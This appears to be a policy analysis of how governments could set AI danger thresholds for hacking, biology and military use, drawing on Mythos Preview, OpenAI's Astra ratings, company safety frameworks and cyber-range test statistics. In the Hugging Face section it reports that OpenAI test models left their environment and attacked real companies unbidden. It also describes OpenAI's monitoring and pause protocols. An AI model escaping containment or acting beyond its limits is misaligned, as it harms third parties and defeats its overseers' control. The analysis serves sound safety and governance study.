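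*Overview*, a set of third-party notes on Mythos Preview's system card, reports that Anthropic judged the model to be below its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's reason was that the model was poor at open-ended scientific reasoning and at deciding which hypotheses were worth pursuing. The same model could therefore be alarming in one field and below the developer's threshold in another, and a single general score would not have shown which field was which.

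### The restricted release and its results

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The company promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. On 6 October 2026, it announced that existing members would move into a wider programme for security professionals, each joining one of its three tiers.

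Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the most detailed results of any partner. It had fixed 22 security flaws in an earlier version of Firefox while working with Opus 4.6. It found and fixed 271 for Firefox 150 with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). Mozilla considers the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, but hadn't seen it find any flaw that an elite human couldn't have found.

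A second post, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), is more useful for interpreting the number. Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high-severity flaw is one that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger. It usually wouldn't let an attacker take over the browser on its own, because Firefox runs each website in a "sandbox", a restricted process that limits the damage, and attackers generally have to combine several exploits to escape it. Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits to test whether an attack would work. Its records also contain many failed attempts by models to escape the sandbox by a route that engineers had already closed.

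The jump from 22 to 271 also overstates the new model's contribution. Mozilla credits both more capable models and a much better harness, which it had built while still using Opus 4.6. Even with that model, the harness found many previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's comparison of 2 exploits with 181 better isolates the model's effect because it used the same experiment for both models, but it measured attacks on the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser with its defences.

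TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* reports Anthropic's statement that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in roughly two months, and that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The figures are Anthropic's own, but Mozilla's published fixes make them more credible.

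People still have to repair the flaws that models find, and more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. The repairs can also cause disruption. After flight groundings, banking problems and Microsoft outages in November 2026, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that maintenance and technical changes were the cause and that the rate of patching was increasing. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that unnamed sources linked most of the outages to hurried, AI-assisted patching. A few months' warning would be valuable because defenders could spread out the repairs.

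### Senator Warner's claim

Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source.

An Associated Press report, published by SecurityWeek as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, supports only part of this. An unnamed US official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that it had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but said this didn't mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

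The Economist also quoted Warner's remark, which social media users turned into a report that AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, responded that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted not adding caveats. Security practitioners also warned against hype in IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), which stresses that AI can speed up the discovery of bugs in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise.

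The claim that Mythos found vulnerabilities in some classified systems within hours is well supported, if one trusts an anonymous official. The stronger claim, that it broke into almost all the classified systems, rests on Senator Warner's account of what a general told him, and Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of AI models at the time. Even the weaker claim would matter to a security agency, but it doesn't establish how far Mythos could have got against defenders who were trying to stop it.

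More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, and they had an interest in regaining access because some of their companies probably used them. If they are right, though, that supports the general view. Several developers would be reaching similar hacking skills at about the same time because their models had all become better programmers.

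### General and specific trends

Epoch AI publishes a widely used measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D*. In its basic form, the method expects a model to score

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. This allows comparisons between models that took different tests, much as an examination board can compare pupils who sat different papers.

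The index is less precise when the tests are too easy. Raising *s*(*C* − *D*) from 0 to 1 increases the expected score from 50 to 73 percent, but raising it from 3 to 4 increases the score from 95 to 98 percent, so a large improvement looks small and a few faulty questions could hide it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same notes on the system card, reports that most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version of the index were below Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's score more uncertain.

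According to Epoch AI, the best models have improved by about 14 points a year on the public index since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on this index. He relied on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam rather than calculating the trend himself. He accepted that Mythos was "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors" but saw no evidence that it was an important step towards broad superintelligence.

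*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis in a forecasting newsletter, uses the same index to argue nearly the opposite, that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. The two readings may conflict less than they seem to, because a company slightly behind its competitors could make a large jump by its own standards and still land close to the industry trend.

Anthropic's version of the index also showed progress speeding up. The company fitted one straight line to its models' scores before a chosen point and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a result above 1 means faster progress. For Mythos Preview, the result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the chosen point. Anthropic attributed the speedup to human research, not to AI automating its work. A government that had promised to act when the rate of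 progress tripled could have decided that Mythos met or missed the threshold, depending on which point it chose.

Measures of hacking gave a clearer signal. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. The UK AI Security Institute also found the model above trend on its cyber tasks. However, *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, leaves open whether the model was exactly on trend or several months ahead on some narrower hacking tests. It also notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a whole network.

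A model can be close to the general trend and still improve suddenly at hacking, because an exploit often depends on a long series of steps. If an attack has 20 steps that all have to work, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete the attack about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will succeed about 36 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, since real models can retry failed steps, but it shows how a moderate improvement in ordinary programming could turn a model that almost never writes a working exploit into one that often does.

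This makes a general index a poor trigger by itself. If officials had set the trigger at an unusually fast rise, whether Mythos met it would have depended on whose index they used. They could instead have chosen a particular score, but before April 2026 nobody knew which score corresponded to dangerous hacking ability. The public index is also less general than its name suggests. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found after 2024 may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify, and would like more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

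Specific tests didn't provide much warning either. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A government watching only for exploits would have seen a success rate near zero, then many successes with the next model. Opus 4.6 could already find serious flaws in Firefox, which was a better clue. Officials who treated finding flaws as a precursor to exploiting them would have had about two months' notice, and a steep rise in coding ability might have given them more.

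A general index could still help officials decide when to run specific tests. Now that Mythos Preview has a score, they can expect another developer's model with a similar score to be good at hacking, and test it before release. The index would be less useful for an ability that no model has yet shown.

More recently, METR has used Anthropic's version of the index to look for automated AI research. In its November 2026 assessment, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia's summary. METR also said that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. A general measure seems better suited to detecting automated research than to detecting hacking, since it tracks the overall pace of improvement.

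### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to classify because it was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of unreleased models when they left the test environment and attacked real companies, which nobody at OpenAI had told them to do.

People who favour specific thresholds can point out that the models needed to be good at hacking to do this, and that a high score on a hacking test would have been a good reason to put them in a more secure environment. The incident did not require them to match humans at law, medicine or office work.

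On the general view, the models used hacking only as a means to a goal they pursued over many steps, and they acted outside the limits their developer had set. A hacking test doesn't measure these tendencies, which could also cause harm through persuasion or control of equipment. A government that classified the incident as "cyber" would therefore learn too little from it.

Both arguments are sound, but the incident doesn't favour a general capability threshold over a cyber one, because neither score measures whether a model tends to break its limits. The incident gives governments a reason to ask how securely developers contain their models, whichever threshold they use.

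### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could use Epoch AI's two existing kinds of index to work out how hacking scores rose with general scores across all models released before Mythos Preview, then predict Mythos Preview's hacking score from its general score. If the prediction came close, general capability would have been a usable warning of hacking ability. If Mythos Preview did far better than predicted, governments would have a strong reason to test hacking separately. Researchers would need to repeat the exercise for later models, because one model isn't enough to settle the question. They would also need to run every model in the same harness (the software around the model), or they might mistake a better harness for a better model.

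A developer could test Anthropic's explanation by training two versions of a model, one with security material in its training data and one without. If both learned to write exploits, the skill would come from general programming and reasoning. If only the model trained on security material did, developers might be able to keep a very capable model from becoming dangerous. Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, so they would probably have to use smaller models, which might behave differently.

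Comparing models from different companies is an easier test. If general improvement is enough to make a model good at writing exploits, models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Chinese developers should become good at it at about the same score on tests of general ability, even though their makers train them differently. A model that reached that score but remained a poor hacker would be strong evidence against this view, provided that its testers had tried hard to bring out its abilities.

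The most important evidence will come from fields other than hacking. Feedback in biology and persuasion is much slower and less reliable than the feedback from a program that crashes, so models may become dangerous in those fields at a much higher general score than Mythos Preview's, or at no predictable score. In that case each field would need its own threshold. If instead models became dangerous in several fields within a generation or two of each other, governments that tested one field at a time would keep falling behind, and a rise in general capability would be a better trigger for testing them all.

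## Where a threshold would lie in cyber, biology and military use

A government that wants a separate threshold for each field can start from those AI companies have already written. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks, and nine of the policies included capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common subjects are biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. Lawmakers have relied on these policies and let each company decide how dangerous a model must be before stricter safeguards apply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice asks for measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

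### The companies' definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger it tracks. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" covers abilities that create a new kind of danger.

In cyber, a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new form of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

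In biology and chemistry, a High model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic technical background, enabling them to create known threats. A Critical model can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the worst agents on the US public health agency's list, or run laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

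Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes, reports that Mythos Preview had probably reached this threshold, partly because its specific advice could save even experts a lot of time.

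The CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, has changed more. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CB-2 later referred to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since version 3.3 of the policy, in May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called this a clarification and wrote in its version log that the purpose was to track the danger more closely. But speeding up a team of experts is easier than replacing the best of them, so a model could plausibly meet the earlier description and not the later one.

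Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if nobody took precautions. In the December 2025 wording that METR quotes, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives a similar definition for cyber but does not specify the attacker.

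| Threshold | Assumed actor | Baseline | Scale of harm | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cyber, High | Not specified | Existing bottlenecks | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Automates attacks or exploits |
| OpenAI cyber, Critical | Anyone, or the model alone | Not specified | As above | Needs no help, or only a general goal |
| OpenAI biology, High | Novice with basic technical training | Tools available in 2021 | As above | Assists a person |
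| OpenAI biology, Critical | Expert, or the model alone | Not specified | As above, possibly millions dead | Assists an expert or does everything |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Not specified | Catastrophic | Assists a person |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Anyone without top specialists | World-leading specialists | Novel weapons | Supplies the expertise |
| Google DeepMind weapons, level 1 | Low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Severe" | Assists a person |
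| Google DeepMind cyber, level 1 | Not specified | Not specified | "Severe" | Not specified |

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 10 percent with the best model already on sale, and 12 percent with a new one. Against OpenAI's 2021 baseline, the new model adds 11 percentage points. Amazon's cyber threshold counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", and if those tools include rival models, the new model adds only 2. With a baseline that moves as new models come out, a company could release a series of models that each add a little, without any of them crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it can make a company restrict a model that gives attackers nothing they can't already get elsewhere. The fixed baseline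 is better for a government trying to notice when the world has become more dangerous, but to decide whether withholding a particular model would help, the government also needs to know what other models can do.

Most company thresholds assume an amateur attacker. The Frontier Model Forum notes that company policies generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its Critical cyber level includes a model that enables a well-resourced expert to carry out new and effective attacks on hardened targets. Focusing on amateurs makes sense for a company that sells to the public, but a security agency also has to worry about foreign intelligence services, which might gain a great deal from a model that an amateur couldn't use.

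Few of the definitions contain numbers. The Frontier Model Forum found that companies describe the uplift that concerns them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and have not agreed on what counts as good security in a target. OpenAI does give a number for AI research. A model counts as Critical if it produces a new generation of models in one fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Dangerous biology has no equivalent measure of speed, because it would be unethical to test whether novices can make a weapon.

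### Capability and risk

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. The Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds more direct but harder to use reliably, because they require estimates of future events. Capability thresholds are now the most common kind in companies' cyber policies.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose *N* groups a year try to carry out a certain attack and a fraction *f* of them can get the model to help. If the model raises their chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the expected number of extra attacks a year is

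*N* × *f* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

If 20 groups can all use the model, and it raises each group's annual chance of an attack from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the expected increase is 0.18 attacks a year, or about one extra attack every five or six years. If safeguards shut out nine of every ten groups, the increase falls to 0.018 attacks a year, or about one every 55 years. Because the model is equally capable in both cases, a capability threshold would give the same result in both, while a limit of one extra attack in 20 years would permit only the second.

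In practice, nobody knows how many groups would try or how many would get past the safeguards, so a company that wanted to release a model could choose hopeful numbers. Capability is easier to check because testers can examine the model itself. A capability threshold is therefore the better signal to start paying attention, but the decision to release a model depends on risk because it must account for who will have access. Google DeepMind combines the two by including "expected harm" in its wording for the capability level. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so its testers have to estimate risk before they can decide whether a model has reached that level.

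Under the "if-then" commitments in Anthropic's original 2023 policy, a model that exceeded a certain ability would require stricter safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on the company's overall assessment of risk, according to the third-party notes *Section 2*. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Mythos Preview remained low, even though the model had become too capable for many of the company's tests. The change may have made Anthropic's assessments more realistic, but it gave outsiders fewer clear commitments to hold the company to.

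OpenAI's two policies show how loosely a capability level can be tied to an amount of harm. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Yet its top cyber tier is almost word for word the same as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. Either the same capability is the right threshold for both amounts of harm, or OpenAI reused a definition without working it out again from the harm.

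### Astra's path to Critical

OpenAI gave its first High rating for hacking to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, and its first Critical rating almost seven months later. OpenAI says it "treated" the February model as High. According to its governance framework, the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it.

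OpenAI's framework requires a High model to have protection against misuse before public release, security controls against theft, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* reports that OpenAI also began a trial of trusted access for cybersecurity work. OpenAI strengthened the protections on later High models. For GPT-5.6, it added detectors that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity.

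The next level, Critical, affected development as well as release. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still unreleased (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It moved the model to more isolated test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused any internal work on it that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

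Several of that summer's measures were responses to a separate incident, in which OpenAI models other than Astra attacked Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) distinguishes some effects of the incident from those of the possible Critical rating. OpenAI had already begun to extend its monitoring of training and tests because of the incident, and the possible rating led it to monitor every use of Astra with tools. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

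OpenAI restarted its largest postponed training run on 28 August under new security requirements, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The company therefore took its strictest measures when it suspected, but had not confirmed, that Astra had reached the threshold, which is the right order for preventing an accident during development.

The confirmed rating mainly affected who could use Astra's hacking skills. OpenAI decided to release the model but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to defenders through a wider programme. It also trained Astra to refuse more often. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that, although Astra had crossed a capability threshold,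 its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

That judgement is hard to check against the framework. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It also wrote the standard, decided when it had met it and ended the pause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 framework, had argued that the document wasn't much of a commitment because its safeguards sections set no level of assurance. The Astra case supports this criticism, since "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached.

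The rating also required judgement. To show that Astra was Critical, OpenAI described a complete attack on a hardened browser and another on a hardened operating system. But the definition requires "many" critical systems and flaws of "all" severity levels, and OpenAI reached its conclusion from the evidence as a whole. A cautious company may reasonably do this, but if a government attached legal duties to the same words, developers would probably argue over how many systems count as "many".

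Anthropic reached a similar result without a comparable rating. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists the subjects tested under its scaling policy as chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Hacking is not on the list, yet Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skill. A company can act without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no rule for predicting whether it will act next time.

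OpenAI has since relied more on reviews at each stage of development. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It has also proposed common industry limits based partly on a general measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

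### Why military use is hardest

A threshold of "AI with military uses" would be useless because AI crossed it long ago. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. A model that translates intercepted messages or schedules aircraft repairs is also useful to an army. A military threshold therefore has to describe an unusually large advantage, which is harder to test than whether a model can do a given task.

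A hacking test can use a copy of the software an attacker would face, but a military test would have to reproduce two opposing forces. Suppose two navies have the same model for finding submarines. One also has decades of sonar recordings, aircraft to check each possible contact and officers who trust the system, while the other has only the model. Their abilities at sea would be very different, but a test of the model would give the same result for both. Because of this adoption problem, which Mitre and the Cipher Brief essay raise, a military trigger has to apply to a fielded system.

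The advantage also depends on the opponent. The first navy might lose it within months if its rival built quieter submarines or learned to produce false contacts. A model can therefore cross a military threshold and later fall below it without changing.

Much of the best evidence for setting a threshold is secret. OpenAI notes that the knowledge needed to make a working nuclear weapon is classified, and that outsiders can't fully study the subject. It therefore treats nuclear and radiological danger as a research topic instead of assigning it High and Critical levels, and says any response would involve consulting the US government. The same difficulty applies to the locations of missile submarines and the weaknesses of air defence networks. Officials with access to these secrets could run a proper test, but they couldn't publish the threshold in much detail without revealing what worried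 them. Biology has some of this problem too, but companies can at least hire biologists and test how much a model helps with harmless laboratory work.

### Candidate military thresholds

The best-developed proposals concern weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's research category covers a model that could help someone create a radiological threat, or significantly speed up development of a nuclear one "while remaining undetected". The detection condition is useful because other countries watch for reactors, enrichment plants and purchases of special equipment. A model that helped a country hide these signs could be more dangerous than one that improved its bomb design. OpenAI also lists physical obstacles that advice alone wouldn't remove, such as obtaining material for the core. A threshold for nuclear help should therefore be based on progress on the steps that hold a programme back.

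A broader threshold could cover faster weapons research. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for state programmes included "substantially accelerating existing processes" as well as designing new weapons. A government could measure acceleration as OpenAI's threshold for AI research does, by comparing the time a project takes with the time it took in a fixed year. For example, it might act if a weapons laboratory could complete in one year a design cycle that took five years in 2024. The laboratory would have to keep good records, and officials would have to separate design time from time spent waiting for materials and physical tests. They could measure this in their own laboratories but could only guess at it in a rival's.

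The most serious candidate for a threshold would be an AI system's ability to threaten nuclear forces. This follows from Mitre's worry about a first strike that prevents retaliation, though Mitre doesn't propose it as a threshold. Countries deter nuclear attack partly by hiding some of their weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers. An AI system that could find all of these weapons, or disable the communications needed to launch them, might convince its owner that a first strike would succeed.

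The threshold would be very high if it required an attacker to be able to find every one of a country's nuclear-armed submarines. Suppose the country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. At least one would still escape about 65 percent of the time, and one may carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. But the danger could begin well before the attacker's chance of finding each submarine reaches 99 percent, because a country that thinks its submarines are becoming easier to find may put its forces on higher alert or plan to launch sooner. Governments would therefore do better to set the threshold at the point where a rival would reasonably begin to doubt that its weapons would survive an attack. They would have to judge where that point lies, because testing a model cannot measure a rival's fears.

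The ability to hack military systems is the most practical candidate, because it overlaps with tests that companies already run. OpenAI gives attacks on military or industrial systems as one reason for its Critical cyber level. Developers can't test a model against real command networks, but they can test it against the commercial operating systems and browsers that armed forces also use. A Critical cyber rating is therefore an imperfect early warning of military danger. A government with classified copies of its own systems could then check whether the danger was real.

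### Drafting a cyber rule

Hacking is also the best subject for a worked example because testers can observe whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a government starts with the phrase "AI that is dangerous in cyberspace" and adds one condition at a time. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Condition | Wording added | Models that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI that is dangerous in cyberspace | None: even a chatbot that drafts convincing phishing emails could count |
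| Target | It takes control of a fully patched, widely used browser or operating system | Models that write phishing emails, repeat published attacks or find flaws they can't exploit |
| Human help | After one instruction from a person without security training | Models that only make experts faster |
| Success rate | On at least three of ten such targets | Models that succeed once by luck or know one program unusually well |
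| Cost | For less than $20,000 per target, including failed attempts | Models that need an enormous computing bill |
| Defender's access | After the target's makers have had the model for 90 days | Models whose discoveries the makers can find and fix in time |

The choice of target affects which existing models would meet the target condition. Claude Opus 4.6 would not meet it on the evidence of its rare successes against Firefox's JavaScript engine, which is only one part of the browser. Mythos Preview would, on Anthropic's account, as would Astra, which built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. Mythos Preview might not have met the condition if the government had instead chosen the software that keeps cloud customers apart, because it found a flaw in such software but couldn't exploit it.

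Applying the condition on human help requires a record of what people contributed, as well as a score. The overnight exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for untrained Anthropic engineers is close to what the rule describes. OpenAI's browser result, by contrast, came from an assessment led by experts. OpenAI concluded that Astra doesn't need a person to guide each step, but an official applying the rule would want to know exactly what the experts contributed.

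Success rate and cost have to work together. A model that succeeds in only 1 percent of attempts seems harmless until someone runs it 300 times, when the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

Three hundred attempts would cost $6,000 at $20 each, well within the budget, and $150,000 at $500 each. The rule should therefore count the targets a model can defeat within the budget and ignore failed attempts, provided that the attacker can fail without being noticed. That is usually true of someone searching a copy of a program for flaws at home, but less so of someone trying to enter a guarded network, where the first failure may raise an alarm.

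A cost limit would also distinguish models with the same skills. OpenAI found that Astra was much more successful than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting a set of recent browser flaws and used far less output. A strict budget might put Astra over the threshold and leave Sol under it, even if Sol could eventually match some of Astra's results. But prices fall, so a model that is too expensive for a criminal this year may cross the threshold next year. Officials would have to recalculate costs for models they had previously judged safe.

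The last condition changes what the rule measures, from the model's skill to the balance between attackers and defenders. For example, once Mozilla had fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, another model that could find only those flaws would have been much less useful for attacking an updated browser. Of the six companies whose cyber thresholds the Frontier Model Forum lists, only Meta includes this balance, in a level for models that can exploit critical flaws "before defenders can find and patch them".

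But this condition would be a mistake in a rule meant to give early warning, because officials would have to wait 90 days to find out whether the model qualified, and during that time it could escape or someone could steal it. Many hospitals and factories also rarely update their old software, so they could still be vulnerable after its makers had fixed every flaw. It would be better to use the first four conditions to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the defenders' progress to decide when to relax the restrictions.

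Even then, the rule would leave out a model that is useless to an amateur but lets a foreign intelligence service do a year's work in a month. The government would need a second rule for that case, based on how much faster a skilled team could break into a well-defended military or industrial network with the model than without it. Testing this would be slow and expensive, and a company couldn't run the most realistic tests alone because they would use classified networks and government hackers.

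## Whether tests can show a crossing in time

Once a government has written a rule about a dangerous ability, it has to identify the models the rule covers while there is still time to act. It would mostly rely on tests run by developers, outside companies and public bodies. These tests can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is, and models can improve a great deal between tests.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

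The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out a long cyberattack. Security specialists call such a simulation a cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test that went roughly as follows:

1. **Design the task.** The danger is that an intruder could take over a real company's network. AISI can't let a model attack one, so it built a small network with a planted route to compromise. A full takeover takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.
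2. **Prepare the model.** The testers told the model to attack, connected it to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.
3. **Run it several times.** A model may succeed once and fail the next time, so the testers recorded how many steps it completed in each of ten attempts.
4. **Compare the result.** AISI had already run earlier models on the same network.
5. **Draw a conclusion about real networks.** AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access to their networks.

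Elicitation happens mainly when testers prepare the model, and it makes a success stronger evidence than a failure. A model that succeeds can clearly do the task in that setting, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little computing time. This is a problem for governments, which often want a test to show that a model is *not* dangerous.

### What ten attempts can show

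In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts at The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished 6 of 10. A government with a threshold of 50 percent might think that Mythos Preview crossed it between the two tests, but ten attempts per version are too few to tell.

A model that really succeeds half the time will finish exactly five of ten attempts only about a quarter of the time. It will finish three or fewer about 17 percent of the time. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent interval, a range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the ends of the interval are

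(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96. For 3 successes in 10, the interval is about 11 to 60 percent, and for 6 in 10 it is about 31 to 83 percent. Both intervals include 50 percent, so the results can't place either version above or below the threshold.

These results don't establish that the newer version was better at this attack. The two versions had nine successes between them, and if they were equally good, the newer one would come out at least three ahead by chance about 18 percent of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment, which the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version never finished.

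More attempts would narrow the interval. A model that finished 60 percent of its attempts would need nearly 100 attempts before the interval excluded 50 percent. With only ten attempts, it would have to finish at least nine.

In December 2026, AISI got a much clearer result from a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated research company with stronger security and no planted attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure problem cut one other run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

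| Model | Range | Successes | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Cost need not prevent testers from running more attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a run in which GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy at $429, so a hundred similar runs would cost about $43,000. The median run took almost 43 hours, but testers with enough equipment could do many at once.

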